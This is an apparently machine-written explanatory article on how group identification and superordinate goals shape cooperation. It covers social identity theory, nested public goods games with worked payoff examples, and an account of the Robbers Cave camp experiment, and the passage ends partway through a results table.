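# Group identification and superordinate goals: how shared identity shapes cooperation among individuals, subgroups and larger groups

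## Basic concepts and the conflict between self, subgroup and whole

Group identification is how strongly people define themselves as members of a group. It matters for cooperation because people act for a team, a town or a country as well as for themselves, sometimes at their own expense. These groups are often nested, so helping one can mean neglecting the larger one that contains it.

Suppose an engineer at a large manufacturer has a free afternoon. She can polish her case for promotion, repair a test script that only her department uses, or write up a fault that costs every department money. Writing up the fault would save the company far more than the script would save her colleagues, but she and they would see only a small share of that saving. Her choice depends partly on who benefits from each option and by how much. Many social psychologists would add that it also depends on whom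 she counts as "us" when she decides.

### Identity, identification and salience

Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, defined *social identity* as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they feel part of. An engineer's social identity may include being an engineer, a Catholic or a Bavarian, but not being quick at mental arithmetic. Tajfel and Turner held that people must take a membership into their own picture of themselves before it can shape how they treat other groups. Being on a firm's payroll is therefore not enough, even if everyone outside the firm thinks of the employee as one of its people.

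An *in-group* is a group a person belongs to, and an *out-group* is one they don't belong to. Tajfel and Turner defined a group as people who see themselves as belonging to the same category, have some emotional stake in belonging to it, and agree to some degree on how good the group is. Members may never have met and may want different things.

*In-group favouritism* means treating members of one's own group better than members of another. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that it need not involve hostility. A person can favour insiders just by giving them help that outsiders don't get, while feeling indifferent towards the outsiders or even admiring them. For example, the engineer who repairs her own department's script does not dislike the accounting department.

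The handbook chapter *Social identity theory* separates the strength of a social identity from its content. The content is what the group is like, including its colours, norms and idea of a good member. The strength is called *group identification*, and researchers often measure it by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "I identify strongly with Europeans". Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, used a picture instead. Participants dragged a small circle labelled "Me" towards a circle that stood for the group, and the researchers converted its final position into a score from 0 to 100. Each participant did this separately for a small group and for the larger group around it. Separate scores can show that a person feels close to both groups, which a single scale from "my department" to "my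 company" could not.

*Salience* is the degree to which an identity is active and guiding behaviour at the moment. It can change within minutes while identification stays roughly the same. The engineer may identify strongly with her department, but this will have very little effect on how she behaves at dinner with an old friend. A budget meeting may make her department salient, and a trade fair full of competitors may make the company salient, though she belongs to both throughout. Tajfel and Turner described a continuum. At one end, two people deal with each other purely as individuals; at the other, purely as members of their groups. They placed old friends near the first end and soldiers of opposing armies near the second, and doubted that anyone ever reaches either end completely.

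Her department is a *subgroup*, and the company is the *superordinate group*, the larger group that contains her department and others. The labels are relative, since the company is itself a subgroup of an industry. Brewer built on the psychologist Gordon Allport's older idea of "concentric loyalties", which holds that attachment to a nation or to humankind can be compatible with attachment to a family or a profession. She added the condition that people must not see the interests of the smaller groups as incompatible with one another, which rules out departments that fight over a single budget.

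### Shared goals and shared identities

Researchers attach the word "superordinate" to goals as well as to identities, and the two are easy to run together.

Muzafer Sherif, who studied groups of boys at summer camps, defined *superordinate goals* in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (1958) as goals that strongly attract the members of two or more groups in conflict but that no group can reach with its own resources. Repairing a broken water supply is such a goal if both groups are thirsty and neither can do the repair alone. A *superordinate identity* is identification with the larger group that contains the separate groups.

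A superordinate goal is mainly a fact about how people's outcomes depend on one another. The people involved have to want the outcome, but an observer could establish the rest from the physical circumstances, such as the state of the pipes and the number of people available to work on them. A superordinate identity is a fact about how people see themselves, which an observer can't establish from those circumstances.

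Group identification and superordinate goals can each exist without the other. Two rival airlines may both need the same runway repaired and be unable to pay for it separately, but this will not make their staff think of themselves as one company. People who grew up in the same town and have since scattered may feel a real bond without having anything they need to achieve together.

Brewer thought the case of the airlines, a common goal without a shared identity, was more dangerous than it looks, because a common goal or threat can worsen relations between sharply separate groups. Members of one group mostly take each other's trust for granted. Two distinct groups that suddenly need each other cannot, and their need makes the lack of trust more noticeable, because each side can see that it might cooperate and lose out to a partner who does not. Sherif had started from the opposite hypothesis,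 that groups in conflict would cooperate when they faced a series of common goals, and that the conflict would gradually ease.

Sherif's disagreement with Tajfel and Turner stems from how each defines a group. For Sherif, a group is people who have interdependent roles and share norms, so being a group comes close to meaning working together. Tajfel and Turner dropped interdependence from the definition and kept the requirement that people define themselves as members.

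Shared goals and shared identity often occur together. People who spend a week working towards one goal may well begin to say "we", and if they then treat each other better, the improvement could come from the goal, the new identity or both. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change one while holding the other constant.

### Social dilemmas and the public goods game

The engineer's afternoon is also an example of a *social dilemma*, a structure that game theorists study without reference to identity. Building on the work of Robyn Dawes, *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each person gets a higher payoff from acting in self-interest (defecting) than from acting for the collective (cooperating), whatever the others do, but everyone gets less if all defect than if all cooperate.

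The usual laboratory version is the *public goods game*. Suppose four people each receive 10 dollars and decide privately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four, regardless of who paid in. Each dollar put in becomes two, and the giver gets back 50 cents, so a player always earns 50 cents more by keeping a dollar, whatever the others do. But if all four keep everything, each leaves with 10 dollars, whereas each would leave with 20 if all gave everything. Economists call the 50 cents returned to the giver per dollar the *marginal per capita return*. When it is below 1 but above one divided by the number of players, each player earns more by keeping money, but the group earns more when its members give.

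Some experimenters use a threshold instead of a multiplier, so that everyone receives a bonus if enough people contribute and no one does otherwise. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that a player whose contribution would tip the group over the threshold does best by contributing. Dawes's first condition then does not hold for that player, and much of the difficulty becomes coordination, since each player has to guess what the others will do.

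### The nested social dilemma

A public goods game has two levels, the person and the group, while the engineer's situation also has a subgroup between them. Wit and Kerr (2002), in *Me versus just us versus us all*, studied this kind of situation with six individuals divided into two subgroups within one collective. It is a *nested social dilemma*, in which self-interest, the subgroup's interest and the interest of the whole all call for different choices.

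An example with invented figures shows how the three come apart. Six people form two subgroups of three. Each has 5 dollars and can divide them among three uses. A dollar kept is worth a dollar. The experimenter multiplies a dollar in the subgroup account by 2.5 and splits the result among the three members of that subgroup, which gives each of them 0.83. The experimenter multiplies a dollar in the collective account by 4 and splits the result among all six, which gives each 0.67. Write k for what a person keeps, S for the total in that person's subgroup account and C for the total in the collective account. The person's earnings are then

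k + (2.5/3) × S + (4/6) × C.

One dollar has the following effects, depending on where its owner puts it.

| Use of one dollar | Owner | Each of 2 subgroup partners | Each of 3 outsiders | Owner's subgroup, total | All six, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subgroup account | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Collective account | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

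The owner does best by keeping the dollar, which earns him or her 1.00, compared with 0.83 from the subgroup account and 0.67 from the collective account. Nothing the other five do changes these figures, so keeping the dollar is always the best choice for someone who cares only about their own earnings. The subgroup does best with the subgroup account, where the dollar earns its members a total of 2.50, compared with 2.00 from the collective account. The six together do best with the collective account.

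If all six keep everything, each ends with 5 dollars. If all give everything to their subgroup, each subgroup account grows from 15 dollars to 37.50, or 12.50 per person. If all give everything to the whole, the collective account grows from 30 dollars to 120, or 20 per person.

That last outcome is hard to sustain. When the other five give everything to the whole, a person who keeps 5 dollars earns 21.67 and reduces the others' earnings to 16.67 each. A whole subgroup can do something similar. If its three members move all their money from the collective account to their own subgroup's account, they earn 22.50 each, while the three people who stayed with the whole earn 10 each. This need not feel like cheating to the first subgroup's members, because they gave every dollar they had to each other.

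The conflict at the middle level depends on the multipliers. If the collective multiplier were above 5, a dollar in the collective account would earn its owner's subgroup more than 2.50, and a loyal member of the subgroup would have no reason to withhold it from the whole group. Above 6, even a selfish player would contribute to the collective account. The collective multiplier in this example is 4, which is in the range where all three interests conflict.

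A dollar in the subgroup account costs its owner 17 cents and brings the two partners $1.67 in total, while a dollar in the collective account costs 33 cents and brings the five others $3.33. In both cases, the others gain ten times what the contributor loses. A player who cares equally about all five others will therefore keep the money if each person's earnings matter less than a tenth as much as his or her own, and will prefer the collective account if they matter more than that. Someone who chooses the subgroup account probably cares more about partners than about outsiders, or expects something back from the partners. A player who values partners as much as himself or herself will still prefer the subgroup account unless outsiders count for at least a quarter as much.

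Researchers can infer less about hostility from this choice. Members of the other subgroup earn the same whether a player puts money in the subgroup account or keeps it. The game gives players no option to harm the other subgroup, so a player who dislikes it and a player who merely prefers his or her own may make the same choice.

Later researchers have varied the design and renamed parts of it. *The evolution of universal cooperation* (2023) calls the subgroup account a "club good", which benefits only members, and the collective account a "public good", from which no one can be excluded. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (2026) calls the two levels local and global. *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation* (2025) keeps the six people in two subgroups of three, but gives each player a single token and adds a second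 stage about movement between the groups.

The design is useful because it lets an experimenter hold the payoffs fixed and change only which group the players have in mind, or do the reverse. This is seldom possible with real groups, and researchers have also studied the problem in other ways. Psychologists have proposed theories of how identity changes behaviour and have run field experiments in summer camps, army platoons and football leagues. In the laboratory, they have made groups out of strangers and then merged them. Others have pooled the results of many studies, compared countries, or surveyed people in working organisations. Computer scientists have simulated learning agents rewarded as individuals, as teams or as a whole system. They have also begun to test which group agents built on large language models favour, and how these agents work together on a shared task.

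## Theories of how identity changes behaviour

A player in the nested dilemma who puts a dollar into the subgroup account gives up 17 cents to benefit two people she may never meet. Theorists broadly agree that she is more likely to do this when she has the subgroup in mind, but they disagree about why. Having a group in mind might change what she wants, what she expects of other people, or the question she asks herself before choosing.

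### Social identity theory

Sherif's realistic group conflict theory explains conflict by what groups stand to gain or lose from each other. In this account, competing for something scarce makes groups hostile to each other and leads members to identify more strongly with their own group. Tajfel and Turner objected that the theory treated this identification "almost as an epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effects of its own.

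If competition for resources breeds hostility, the groups at the bottom of a society should resent the dominant group most. Yet Tajfel and Turner noted that earlier studies had often found members of these groups, including Black Americans, French Canadians and Maori, disparaging their own group and admiring the dominant one. By the 1970s the same groups were describing themselves in positive terms and pressing their claims harder, although they were often less deprived than before. Tajfel and Turner concluded that this new view of their own group had helped to revive the conflict over resources.

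Their other evidence came from *minimal group* experiments. The experimenters divided people into two groups on a trivial basis, or openly at random, and asked each person to split money between two others, identified only by a code number and a group. Nobody could award money to themselves, and the groups had no history or conflict. Participants still favoured their own group, though many also tried to be fair. They often cared more about getting more than the other group than about how much their own group received. In a simplified example, they would choose 12 for their own group and 6 for the other over 15 for each.

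Social identity theory explains this with three assumptions: people want to think well of themselves, part of their self-image comes from their groups, and they judge a group by comparing it with other groups. They therefore want their own group to do better than other groups on something that matters to them. If it doesn't, they may try to leave it or make it more distinctive. The comparison also has to be relevant. An engineer may care whether her department outperforms the testing department, but not how it compares with the canteen staff.

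On this view, the money in the minimal group experiments mattered mostly as a measure of which group was ahead. Turner called this kind of rivalry *social competition*, and contrasted it with realistic competition, in which the groups want a prize that only one of them can have.

Critics suspected that the participants were simply doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that very few had guessed the hypothesis, and that those few did not always act on it. Tajfel added that if a hint about groups is enough to produce competition, critics still have to explain why it doesn't produce fairness, or a joint effort to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters. This is a good reply, but people may still bring habits learned in real groups into the laboratory.

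In the nested dilemma, a player who wanted only to put their subgroup ahead of the other would rank the collective account last, below keeping the money. A dollar in the subgroup account puts the subgroup $2.50 further ahead and a dollar kept puts it $1.00 further ahead, but a dollar in the collective account leaves the gap unchanged because both subgroups gain $2.00. A player who wanted only to enrich the subgroup would rank the collective account second. Social identity theory thus gives a reason why people might favour a subgroup at the expense of the whole, but it is less useful for explaining why strangers inside one large group would help each other.

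### Self-categorization theory

Turner took up that problem after Tajfel's death in 1982. He and several colleagues published self-categorization theory in a 1987 book, *Rediscovering the Social Group*. Hornsey (2008) recounts in *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* that they stopped treating the personal and the group-based as two ends of one line and described the self at several levels of inclusiveness. At the lowest level, a person is an individual who differs from other individuals. In the middle, she is a member of one group rather than another, and at the top she is a human being. The middle level can have finer layers, such as department and company.

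Turner and his colleagues also assumed a *functional antagonism* between levels, meaning that as one becomes more salient, the others become less so. This makes it harder to explain why some people seem to feel like members of a department and of a company at once.

When a group identity becomes salient, people see themselves less as unique individuals and more as interchangeable examples of the group. Turner called this *depersonalization*. People still have a sense of self, but it temporarily becomes that of a typical group member. An engineer, for example, takes her cues about what to think and do from her idea of what engineers are like.

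Morrison (1997), in *Social cooperation*, applies this to social dilemmas. Turner argued that "to the degree that the self is depersonalized, so too is self-interest". A person who thinks of herself as part of a "we" therefore sees contributing to the group as serving her own interest, whereas researchers usually describe cooperation as a sacrifice of self-interest. Turner predicted that anything that makes a shared membership more salient will increase cooperation inside the group and competition against other groups, and that anything that draws attention to members as separate individuals will reduce cooperation.

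The theory therefore needs to explain when an identity becomes salient. It defines salience as readiness times fit. Readiness, which Turner and his colleagues also called accessibility, is how easily a category comes to a person's mind, either because she uses it often or because something has just reminded her of it. Fit is how well the category matches the people in front of her. Multiplying the two means that each matters more when the other is high, although there is no scale for calculating the product exactly.

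*Normative fit*, one of the two parts of fit, is high when people behave as an observer would expect from their category. Morrison's example of low normative fit is a room in which the psychologists are drawing vectors and the physicists are explaining a classic psychology experiment. A psychologist who walks in has less reason than usual to see herself as one of the psychologists, even though both professions are present.

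*Comparative fit* depends on who else is present. Its measure is the *meta-contrast ratio*, which is the average difference between the members of a possible group and everyone else present, divided by the average difference among the members. The higher the ratio, the more likely people are to see the members as a group.

Suppose the engineer is in a meeting with one colleague from her design department and two people from testing. Each has rated, from 0 to 100, how important it is to fix every fault before a launch. The designers gave ratings of 80 and 84, and the testers gave 86 and 90. A designer and a tester differ by 6 on average, and the two designers differ by 4, so the ratio for "designers" is 6/4, or 1.5. Then two people from sales join the meeting, with ratings of 43 and 47.

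| Who counts as "us" | Average difference from everyone else present | Average difference among "us" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers, before sales arrives | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| The designers, after sales arrives | 21.5 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Designers and testers together, after sales arrives | 40 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Before sales arrived, "designers and testers together" had no ratio, because there was nobody outside the category to compare them with. Now it is the best-fitting group the engineer could belong to. The two departments have become one group of engineers, although none of the four has changed an opinion or helped the others.

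The result depends on what people are comparing. If the six had been discussing parking spaces, the testers might have sided with sales. A third party unites two groups only if it differs from both of them on the issue everyone is focused on.

Sherif held that working together towards a shared goal makes people into a group. Turner suggested that people may first have to see themselves as a group before their dependence on one another leads them to cooperate. Morrison cites the many experiments in which players' earnings depended on one another and few of them cooperated. But the theory's central claim about motivation, that people who see themselves as the same will treat one another's gains as their own, is only asserted, and it can be interpreted in at least three ways.

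### Goal transformation

Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, sort explanations of favouritism by a distinction that economists use. *Preferences* are what people want, and *beliefs* are what they expect to happen. Goal transformation is an explanation in terms of preferences. When a group identity becomes salient, the group's outcome gains weight in the person's own decision. A simple way to write this is

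utility = (1 − a) × own payoff + a × group total,

where the group total includes the person's own payoff. At a = 0 the player is purely selfish, and at a = 1 only the total matters.

In the nested dilemma, a dollar that a person keeps is worth 1 to her and adds 1 to the total of any group she belongs to, so its utility under the formula is 1 for any value of a.

For a player who has her subgroup in mind, the subgroup account returns 0.83 to her and 2.50 to the subgroup, which gives a utility of 0.83 + 1.67a. This is greater than 1 once a exceeds 0.1. The collective account returns 0.67 to her and 2.00 to the subgroup, which gives a utility of 0.67 + 1.33a. This is lower than the utility of the subgroup account at every value of a, so she will never choose the collective account.

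If she has the whole group of six in mind, she gives equal weight to all five others. The subgroup account still gives 0.83 + 1.67a, but the collective account now gives 0.67 + 3.33a and is best once a exceeds 0.1, the threshold already worked out for such a player.

| Weight on the group (a) | Group in mind | Keep | Subgroup account | Collective account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Subgroup | **1.00** | 0.92 | 0.73 |
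| 0.05 | All six | **1.00** | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | Subgroup | 1.00 | **1.17** | 0.93 |
| 0.20 | All six | 1.00 | 1.17 | **1.33** |

Whether a person gives depends on how loyal she feels to a group, and the money goes to the group she has in mind. A manager who tried to get more help for the company by strengthening employees' loyalty to their departments would therefore increase giving to the departments but not to the company.

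People may also hold a *dual identity*, identifying with both the subgroup and the larger group. Suppose a player puts weight a on the subgroup's total, weight b on the total for all six, and the rest on her own payoff. She then prefers the collective account to the subgroup account when b exceeds 0.1 + 0.2a. If she puts a weight of 0.3 on her subgroup, she needs a weight of more than 0.16 on the whole. Under these payoffs, subgroup loyalty moderately increases the attachment to the whole that she needs to choose the collective account.

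This explanation is hard to test because a is easy to adjust after the fact. If a player gives, a researcher can always say that her a must have been above 0.1. A test needs separate evidence that the weight has changed, such as her answers on an identification scale or an experimental change in which group is salient. The explanation also leaves no role for trust in this game. Each dollar has the same effect whatever the others do, so a player with an a of 0.2 should still give even if she is sure that the other five will keep everything.

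### Bounded generalized reciprocity

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues instead explained favouritism by people's beliefs. Under their theory of *bounded generalized reciprocity*, people help members of their own group because they expect the group to help them. Everett and colleagues identify three main ideas in the theory. People trust members of their own group by default, they want to keep a good reputation within it, and they expect help to come back from the group in general rather than from the person they helped, which is why the reciprocity is "generalized". It is "bounded" because it is limited to the group.

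This explains cooperation in repeated workplace dealings more easily than in minimal groups, where members are anonymous and the group dissolves within the hour. Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social exchange and solidarity*, treat giving in such groups as a default strategy that guards against the more serious of two mistakes. A person who helps when nobody would have found out about a refusal loses a little money, but one who refuses and is found out may lose their good reputation. If giving costs 17 cents and a bad reputation would cost $5, giving is worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery is above about 3 per cent. A habit formed under those odds would carry over into a laboratory unless something made it obvious that no reputation was at stake.

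The theory can give the same threshold in the nested dilemma as goal transformation does. A player earns 83 cents for every dollar that a subgroup partner puts into the subgroup account. If she believes that giving a dollar will lead each of her two partners to give an extra 10 cents, she expects to earn 17 cents from their giving, which is exactly what giving the dollar costs her. The threshold is also 10 cents for the collective account, where giving a dollar costs her 33 cents and an extra 10 cents from each of the other five players earns her 33 cents. So when a player gives to her subgroup, we cannot tell from her choice alone whether she puts a weight of more than 0.1 on its total or is selfish and expects more than 10 cents on the dollar from each partner.

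A selfish player will contribute only if she thinks that her own conduct affects what she will receive, through her reputation or a risk of punishment. Expecting others to cooperate is not enough because, as Brewer points out in *Social Identity, Depersonalized Trust, and Social Cohesion*, it removes the fear of wasting a contribution but not the temptation to take advantage of other people's contributions. A theory in which identity merely made people more optimistic about each other would therefore not explain why selfish players contribute, but Yamagishi's theory can, because it includes the belief that their own conduct affects what they receive.

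Everett and colleagues' main reservation is that Yamagishi and others have mostly tested the theory on artificial groups. People may not care enough about a group formed ten minutes ago for their preferences to shift. Preferences could matter more in families, regiments or old firms.

### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold proposed that identifying with a group first changes how a person reasons, rather than what she wants or believes. She asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" She works out which combination of everybody's actions would be best for the group and does her part in it.

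This differs from goal transformation, although the two are hard to separate in most dilemmas. The *Hi-Lo game* shows the difference. Two players who cannot communicate each choose High or Low. They get 10 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Nearly everyone thinks High is the obvious choice.

Standard game theory has trouble explaining why players would choose High. Each player does best by matching the choice they expect from the other, who is in the same position, so each choice depends on a guess about the other's guess. Both choosing High is stable because neither player would want to switch alone, but both choosing Low is stable for the same reason.

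Caring more about the group does not solve this puzzle. Under the utility formula, both choosing High is worth (1 − a) × 10 + a × 20, or 10 × (1 + a). Both choosing Low is worth 1 × (1 + a), and a mismatch is still worth 0. Every payoff is multiplied by 1 + a, so two players fully devoted to the group face the same puzzle as two selfish ones. Asking what "we" should do solves it, because the players then compare the four possible combinations, and High with High is the best.

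A sceptic can reply that people don't need a "we" to choose High. Someone with no idea what the other player will do should choose High if there is more than a one in eleven chance that the other does too. Some people probably do reason this way. Defenders of team reasoning answer that this reasoning works only if you treat the other player as someone who picks more or less at random, when she is just as able to think the problem through.

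In the nested dilemma, a team reasoner will choose the subgroup account if they see the subgroup as the team, and the collective account if they see all six people as the team. Bacharach thought that the switch to "we" depends on how people frame a situation, which fits well with the idea of salience. He expected people to make this switch more readily when they see that they share interests and might fail to serve them by acting separately.

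Sugden added that a member has reason to play her part only if she can be confident that the others are reasoning the same way. In his version, a player who doubts the other five may keep her money, while a player with transformed goals would still give. So trust matters even to someone who wants only what is best for the group.

### Identification as a consequence of cooperation

In all of these explanations except Yamagishi's, identification comes before cooperation. De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023) argue in *Group formation and the evolution of human social organization* that the reverse order is more likely.

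This account begins with strangers who belong to no group. When one person helps another, the helper loses c and the other person gains a larger amount, b, so two people who help each other each gain b − c. A purely selfish person would not start. But in some situations, such as facing a common threat, the action that is best for one stranger is also best for the other, so helping first carries little risk. People who have gained from helping seek each other out again. They also hear from others who is reliable, and choose partners with good reputations. This produces a cluster of people who cooperate mainly with one another. Over time they develop shared norms, habits and ways of speaking, which give them a group to identify with.

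De Dreu and colleagues mainly object that theories that start from identity cannot explain how a group begins, because people cannot identify with a group that does not yet exist. They also describe a model in which the weight a person puts on a partner's payoff rises after the partner has given help worth more than the help they received in return. This weight plays much the same role as a in the utility formula, but it is a record of past cooperation. They suggest that self-reported identification may often be an "epiphenomenon", the word Tajfel and Turner used in 1979 to describe the mistake they wanted to correct.

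Identity theorists' best reply to the objection that cooperation produces identity comes from experiments with random assignment. People grouped by a coin toss have no history of cooperating with their new group that could have produced the identity, so if they then treat its members better, the category must have come first. Brewer makes a similar point about experiments in which researchers changed which of two existing identities was salient. This also changed participants' willingness to conserve a shared resource, although the resource itself stayed the same.

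This shows that being placed in a category can cause people to cooperate, but not how. De Dreu and colleagues could answer that people have spent their lives in groups where cooperation benefits them, and that the coin toss merely triggers the habit. Yamagishi explains minimal groups the same way. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a theory of how groups first arose need not explain what a person thinks when choosing between two accounts.

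Reverse causation is the most serious problem for studies that measure identification with a questionnaire and find that people with higher scores give more. Those people could easily have scored higher because their group had treated its members well. Reverse causation is much less of a problem for experiments that change an identity and then measure behaviour.

### Where the predictions differ

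Ordinary cooperation within a group fits all of these theories, so researchers have looked for unusual situations in which the theories predict different behaviour. The table shows what each theory predicts when people make a single choice and will not meet again.

| Situation | Social identity theory | Goal transformation | Bounded generalized reciprocity | Team reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
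| Nobody can trace the choice to the person who made it | Favouritism remains | Favouritism remains | Favouritism shrinks once people realise they have no reputation to protect | Favouritism remains if members expect each other to think as a team |
| The giver knows that both belong to the same group, but the partner doesn't | Favouritism remains | Favouritism remains | Favouritism disappears | In Sugden's version, favouritism disappears |
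| An out-group member compared with a stranger of unknown group | The out-group member may get less | Both get the same | Both get the same | Both get the same |

Anonymity is the least decisive of these tests, because a supporter of Yamagishi's theory can attribute any remaining favouritism to habit, arguing that the participants had not fully taken in that nobody was watching. Some identity theorists make a stronger prediction than the one in the table and expect anonymity to increase group-minded behaviour. Hornsey describes the argument of Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes that people who cannot be told apart think of themselves less as individuals, and so follow the norms of whichever group is salient. Whether that makes them more generous depends on what those norms are.

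A sharper test is to tell only the giver that the two people share a group. The recipient is still a member of the giver's group, but doesn't know that the giver is one too. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, used this to test a version of goal transformation proposed by Brent Simpson. In Simpson's model, sharing a group reduces greed, the temptation to profit from someone else's cooperation, but not the fear of being exploited. Testing it therefore requires a game in which the giver can't be exploited, such as the *dictator game*, where one person divides a sum of money and the other receives a share. Simpson's model predicts favouritism whether or not the recipient knows that they share a group, while Yamagishi's predicts it only when both know.

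If favouritism disappears when only one person knows that the two share a group, as it has in several of Yamagishi's experiments, that counts against the idea that people simply give more weight to fellow members' payoffs. It does not count against every theory based on identity, since Brewer also holds that trust based on a shared identity requires each person to know that the other knows they share a group. Her reason is that this trust depends on expecting a partner to act as a fellow member.

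The comparison with strangers of unknown group is meant to separate helping one's own side from harming the other, but participants may guess which group the stranger belongs to. In an experiment with two equal groups, a participant may think the stranger has about an even chance of being on her own side. If she gives 60 to members of her own group and 40 to members of the other, she might reasonably give the stranger 50. The out-group member then gets 10 less than the stranger, even though the participant has no wish to hurt anyone. Such a shortfall could therefore come from hostility or from guesswork about the stranger. If out-group members and strangers get the same amount, hostility probably plays little part.

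## Field experiments in camps, army platoons and football leagues

Everett and colleagues' main worry about artificial groups is that people may not care much about them. Field experiments avoid this problem because group members live, train or play together for days or weeks. The best known took place at a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954. Its record supports only part of the textbook conclusion that shared goals can turn enemies into friends.

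### Two groups at Robbers Cave

Muzafer Sherif's team brought 22 boys aged about 11 to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park and housed them in two groups of 11. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) reports that the boys did not know each other, came from settled middle-class Protestant families and had no record of trouble at home or at school. Any hostility between them would therefore be hard to attribute to old prejudices or unhappy childhoods. The team matched the two groups on athletic ability and other skills, using observations at schools, teachers' reports and interviews in the boys' homes. At the camp, the researchers posed as staff and took notes without the boys' knowledge.

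In the first stage the groups lived apart, and initially neither knew the other existed. Each group had to do tasks that needed several people, such as making a meal when everyone was hungry. Both soon had leaders, rules, favourite songs and names (the Rattlers and the Eagles).

The Rattlers resented hearing other boys play on what they regarded as their ball field. Both groups were asking to challenge the other at baseball before they had met and before the staff had offered any prizes. Tajfel and Turner might have taken this as a sign that belonging to a group is enough to start a rivalry, though eleven-year-old boys with a baseball diamond might want a match anyway.

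### The tournament

The second stage was a several-day tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, touch football, tent-pitching, cabin inspections, skits and a treasure hunt. The winning group would get a trophy, and each of its members a medal and a four-bladed knife. The losers would get nothing, and no boy could win a knife by himself. This tied each boy's interests to his group's and set the groups' interests against each other.

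The insults began at the first baseball game, when an injured Rattler who arrived late started shouting at the Eagles before he had spoken to anyone. For two days the winners still gave three cheers for the losers. After losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The next morning the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag in return, and the staff had to break up the fights.

The staff had done much to bring this about. Sherif and colleagues write that they included cabin inspections and other events judged by the staff so that they could manipulate the points and keep both groups hopeful until the last day. On the morning after the first flag-burning, they timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would reach the ball field first and find what was left of their flag. Two homesick Eagles had already gone home, and the staff feared that the remaining nine would break up as a group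 if they lost. So the staff made sure that the Eagles won the treasure hunt, which decided the tournament.

Gina Perry, a psychologist and writer, later searched Sherif's archives and interviewed his staff and some of the former campers. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) adds to the official account that Sherif's graduate student O. J. Harvey picked athletic boys because he and Sherif expected them to be more competitive. It also reports that two cooks threatened to quit over the swearing and food-throwing, which the staff did nothing to discourage. Perry writes that staff supplied the matches for flag-burning, whereas in Sherif's account one of the Eagles found them.

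Some of these boys, or their brothers, had been to scout or church camps, where adults stepped in when boys misbehaved, so at Robbers Cave they could easily have taken the men's silence as permission. The tournament shows that competition can make ordinary boys hostile within days when the adults in charge tolerate the hostility and sometimes help it along, but not how hostile the boys would have become without that help.

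### Contact without a shared task

The third stage began by testing whether hostile groups would soften if they simply met as equals. Many people at the time thought they would, but Sherif expected them not to. Over two days the staff brought the groups together seven times, for between 15 minutes and about an hour each time. The boys ate together, watched short films and let off firecrackers on the Fourth of July. At each meeting, the staff withdrew and let the boys interact on their own.

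The boys sat with their own group and traded insults, and two of the meals ended in food fights. During one session a Rattler noticed that the pencils were "Eagle" brand and dropped his, saying he would not touch anything to do with the Eagles. Most of the other Rattlers then dropped theirs.

Sherif and colleagues concluded that contact by itself does not reduce hostility. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that two days of contact did not reduce it straight after a bitter contest. The competition also continued into the first of the seven meetings, which was the second half of a bean-picking contest that the Rattlers won for a prize of five dollars.

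### Water, a film and a stalled truck

On the second afternoon the team introduced its first superordinate goal. The staff had shut the valve on the camp's water tank, covered it with boulders and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They told the thirsty boys that the water system had failed and that finding the fault would take about 25 people. The groups searched separate stretches of the water line and met at the tank. Boys from both groups took turns pulling at the sacking for more than half an hour before a staff member finished removing it with wrenches. The Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had not brought canteens.

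At supper that evening the two groups threw food at each other again. They stopped the next morning, after the cook told them that cleaning up would leave her too little time to cook such good meals. Sherif and colleagues mention this only briefly, but it complicates their account because the boys stopped after an adult asked them to, although she appealed to something both groups wanted.

The next goal was a film. The staff offered to get *Treasure Island*, but said it would cost $15 and the camp could not pay the whole sum. The boys agreed that each group should pay $3.50, which came to 31 cents for each of the 11 Rattlers and 39 cents for each of the nine Eagles. They were cooperating, but as two groups. If they had thought of themselves as 20 boys who wanted to see a film, they would probably have paid 35 cents each.

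The staff then took everyone to a lake 60 miles away. They had mixed up the tent parts so that neither group could pitch its tent without trading with the other. Before lunch, the driver who was supposed to fetch the food pretended that the truck had stalled. The boys tied their tug-of-war rope to the bumper and pulled. On the first pull, nearly all the Eagles were on one side of the rope and nearly all the Rattlers on the other, but by the second they had mixed. When the driver faked another stall before supper, the boys lined up without regard to group from the start.

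The old division between the groups kept reappearing. After a day trip on which all the boys shared one truck and alternated between the two groups' songs, they formed two separate lines for supper but then sat at mixed tables.

On the bus home, the Rattlers still had their five dollars from the bean contest. Their leader suggested buying malted milks for everyone, and the others agreed. Several Rattlers told the observers they knew the money would have bought everything they wanted if they had kept it for themselves. This is one of the clearest signs of change in the record, because the group spent its own money on everyone. But they did it in public on the last day of camp, so we can't rule out that they wanted to look generous.

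### How much the boys changed

After the tournament and again at the end of camp, the team asked the boys whom they liked and disliked and had them rate the other group on traits such as being brave or sneaky.

| Measure | Rattlers, after tournament | Rattlers, end of camp | Eagles, after tournament | Eagles, end of camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
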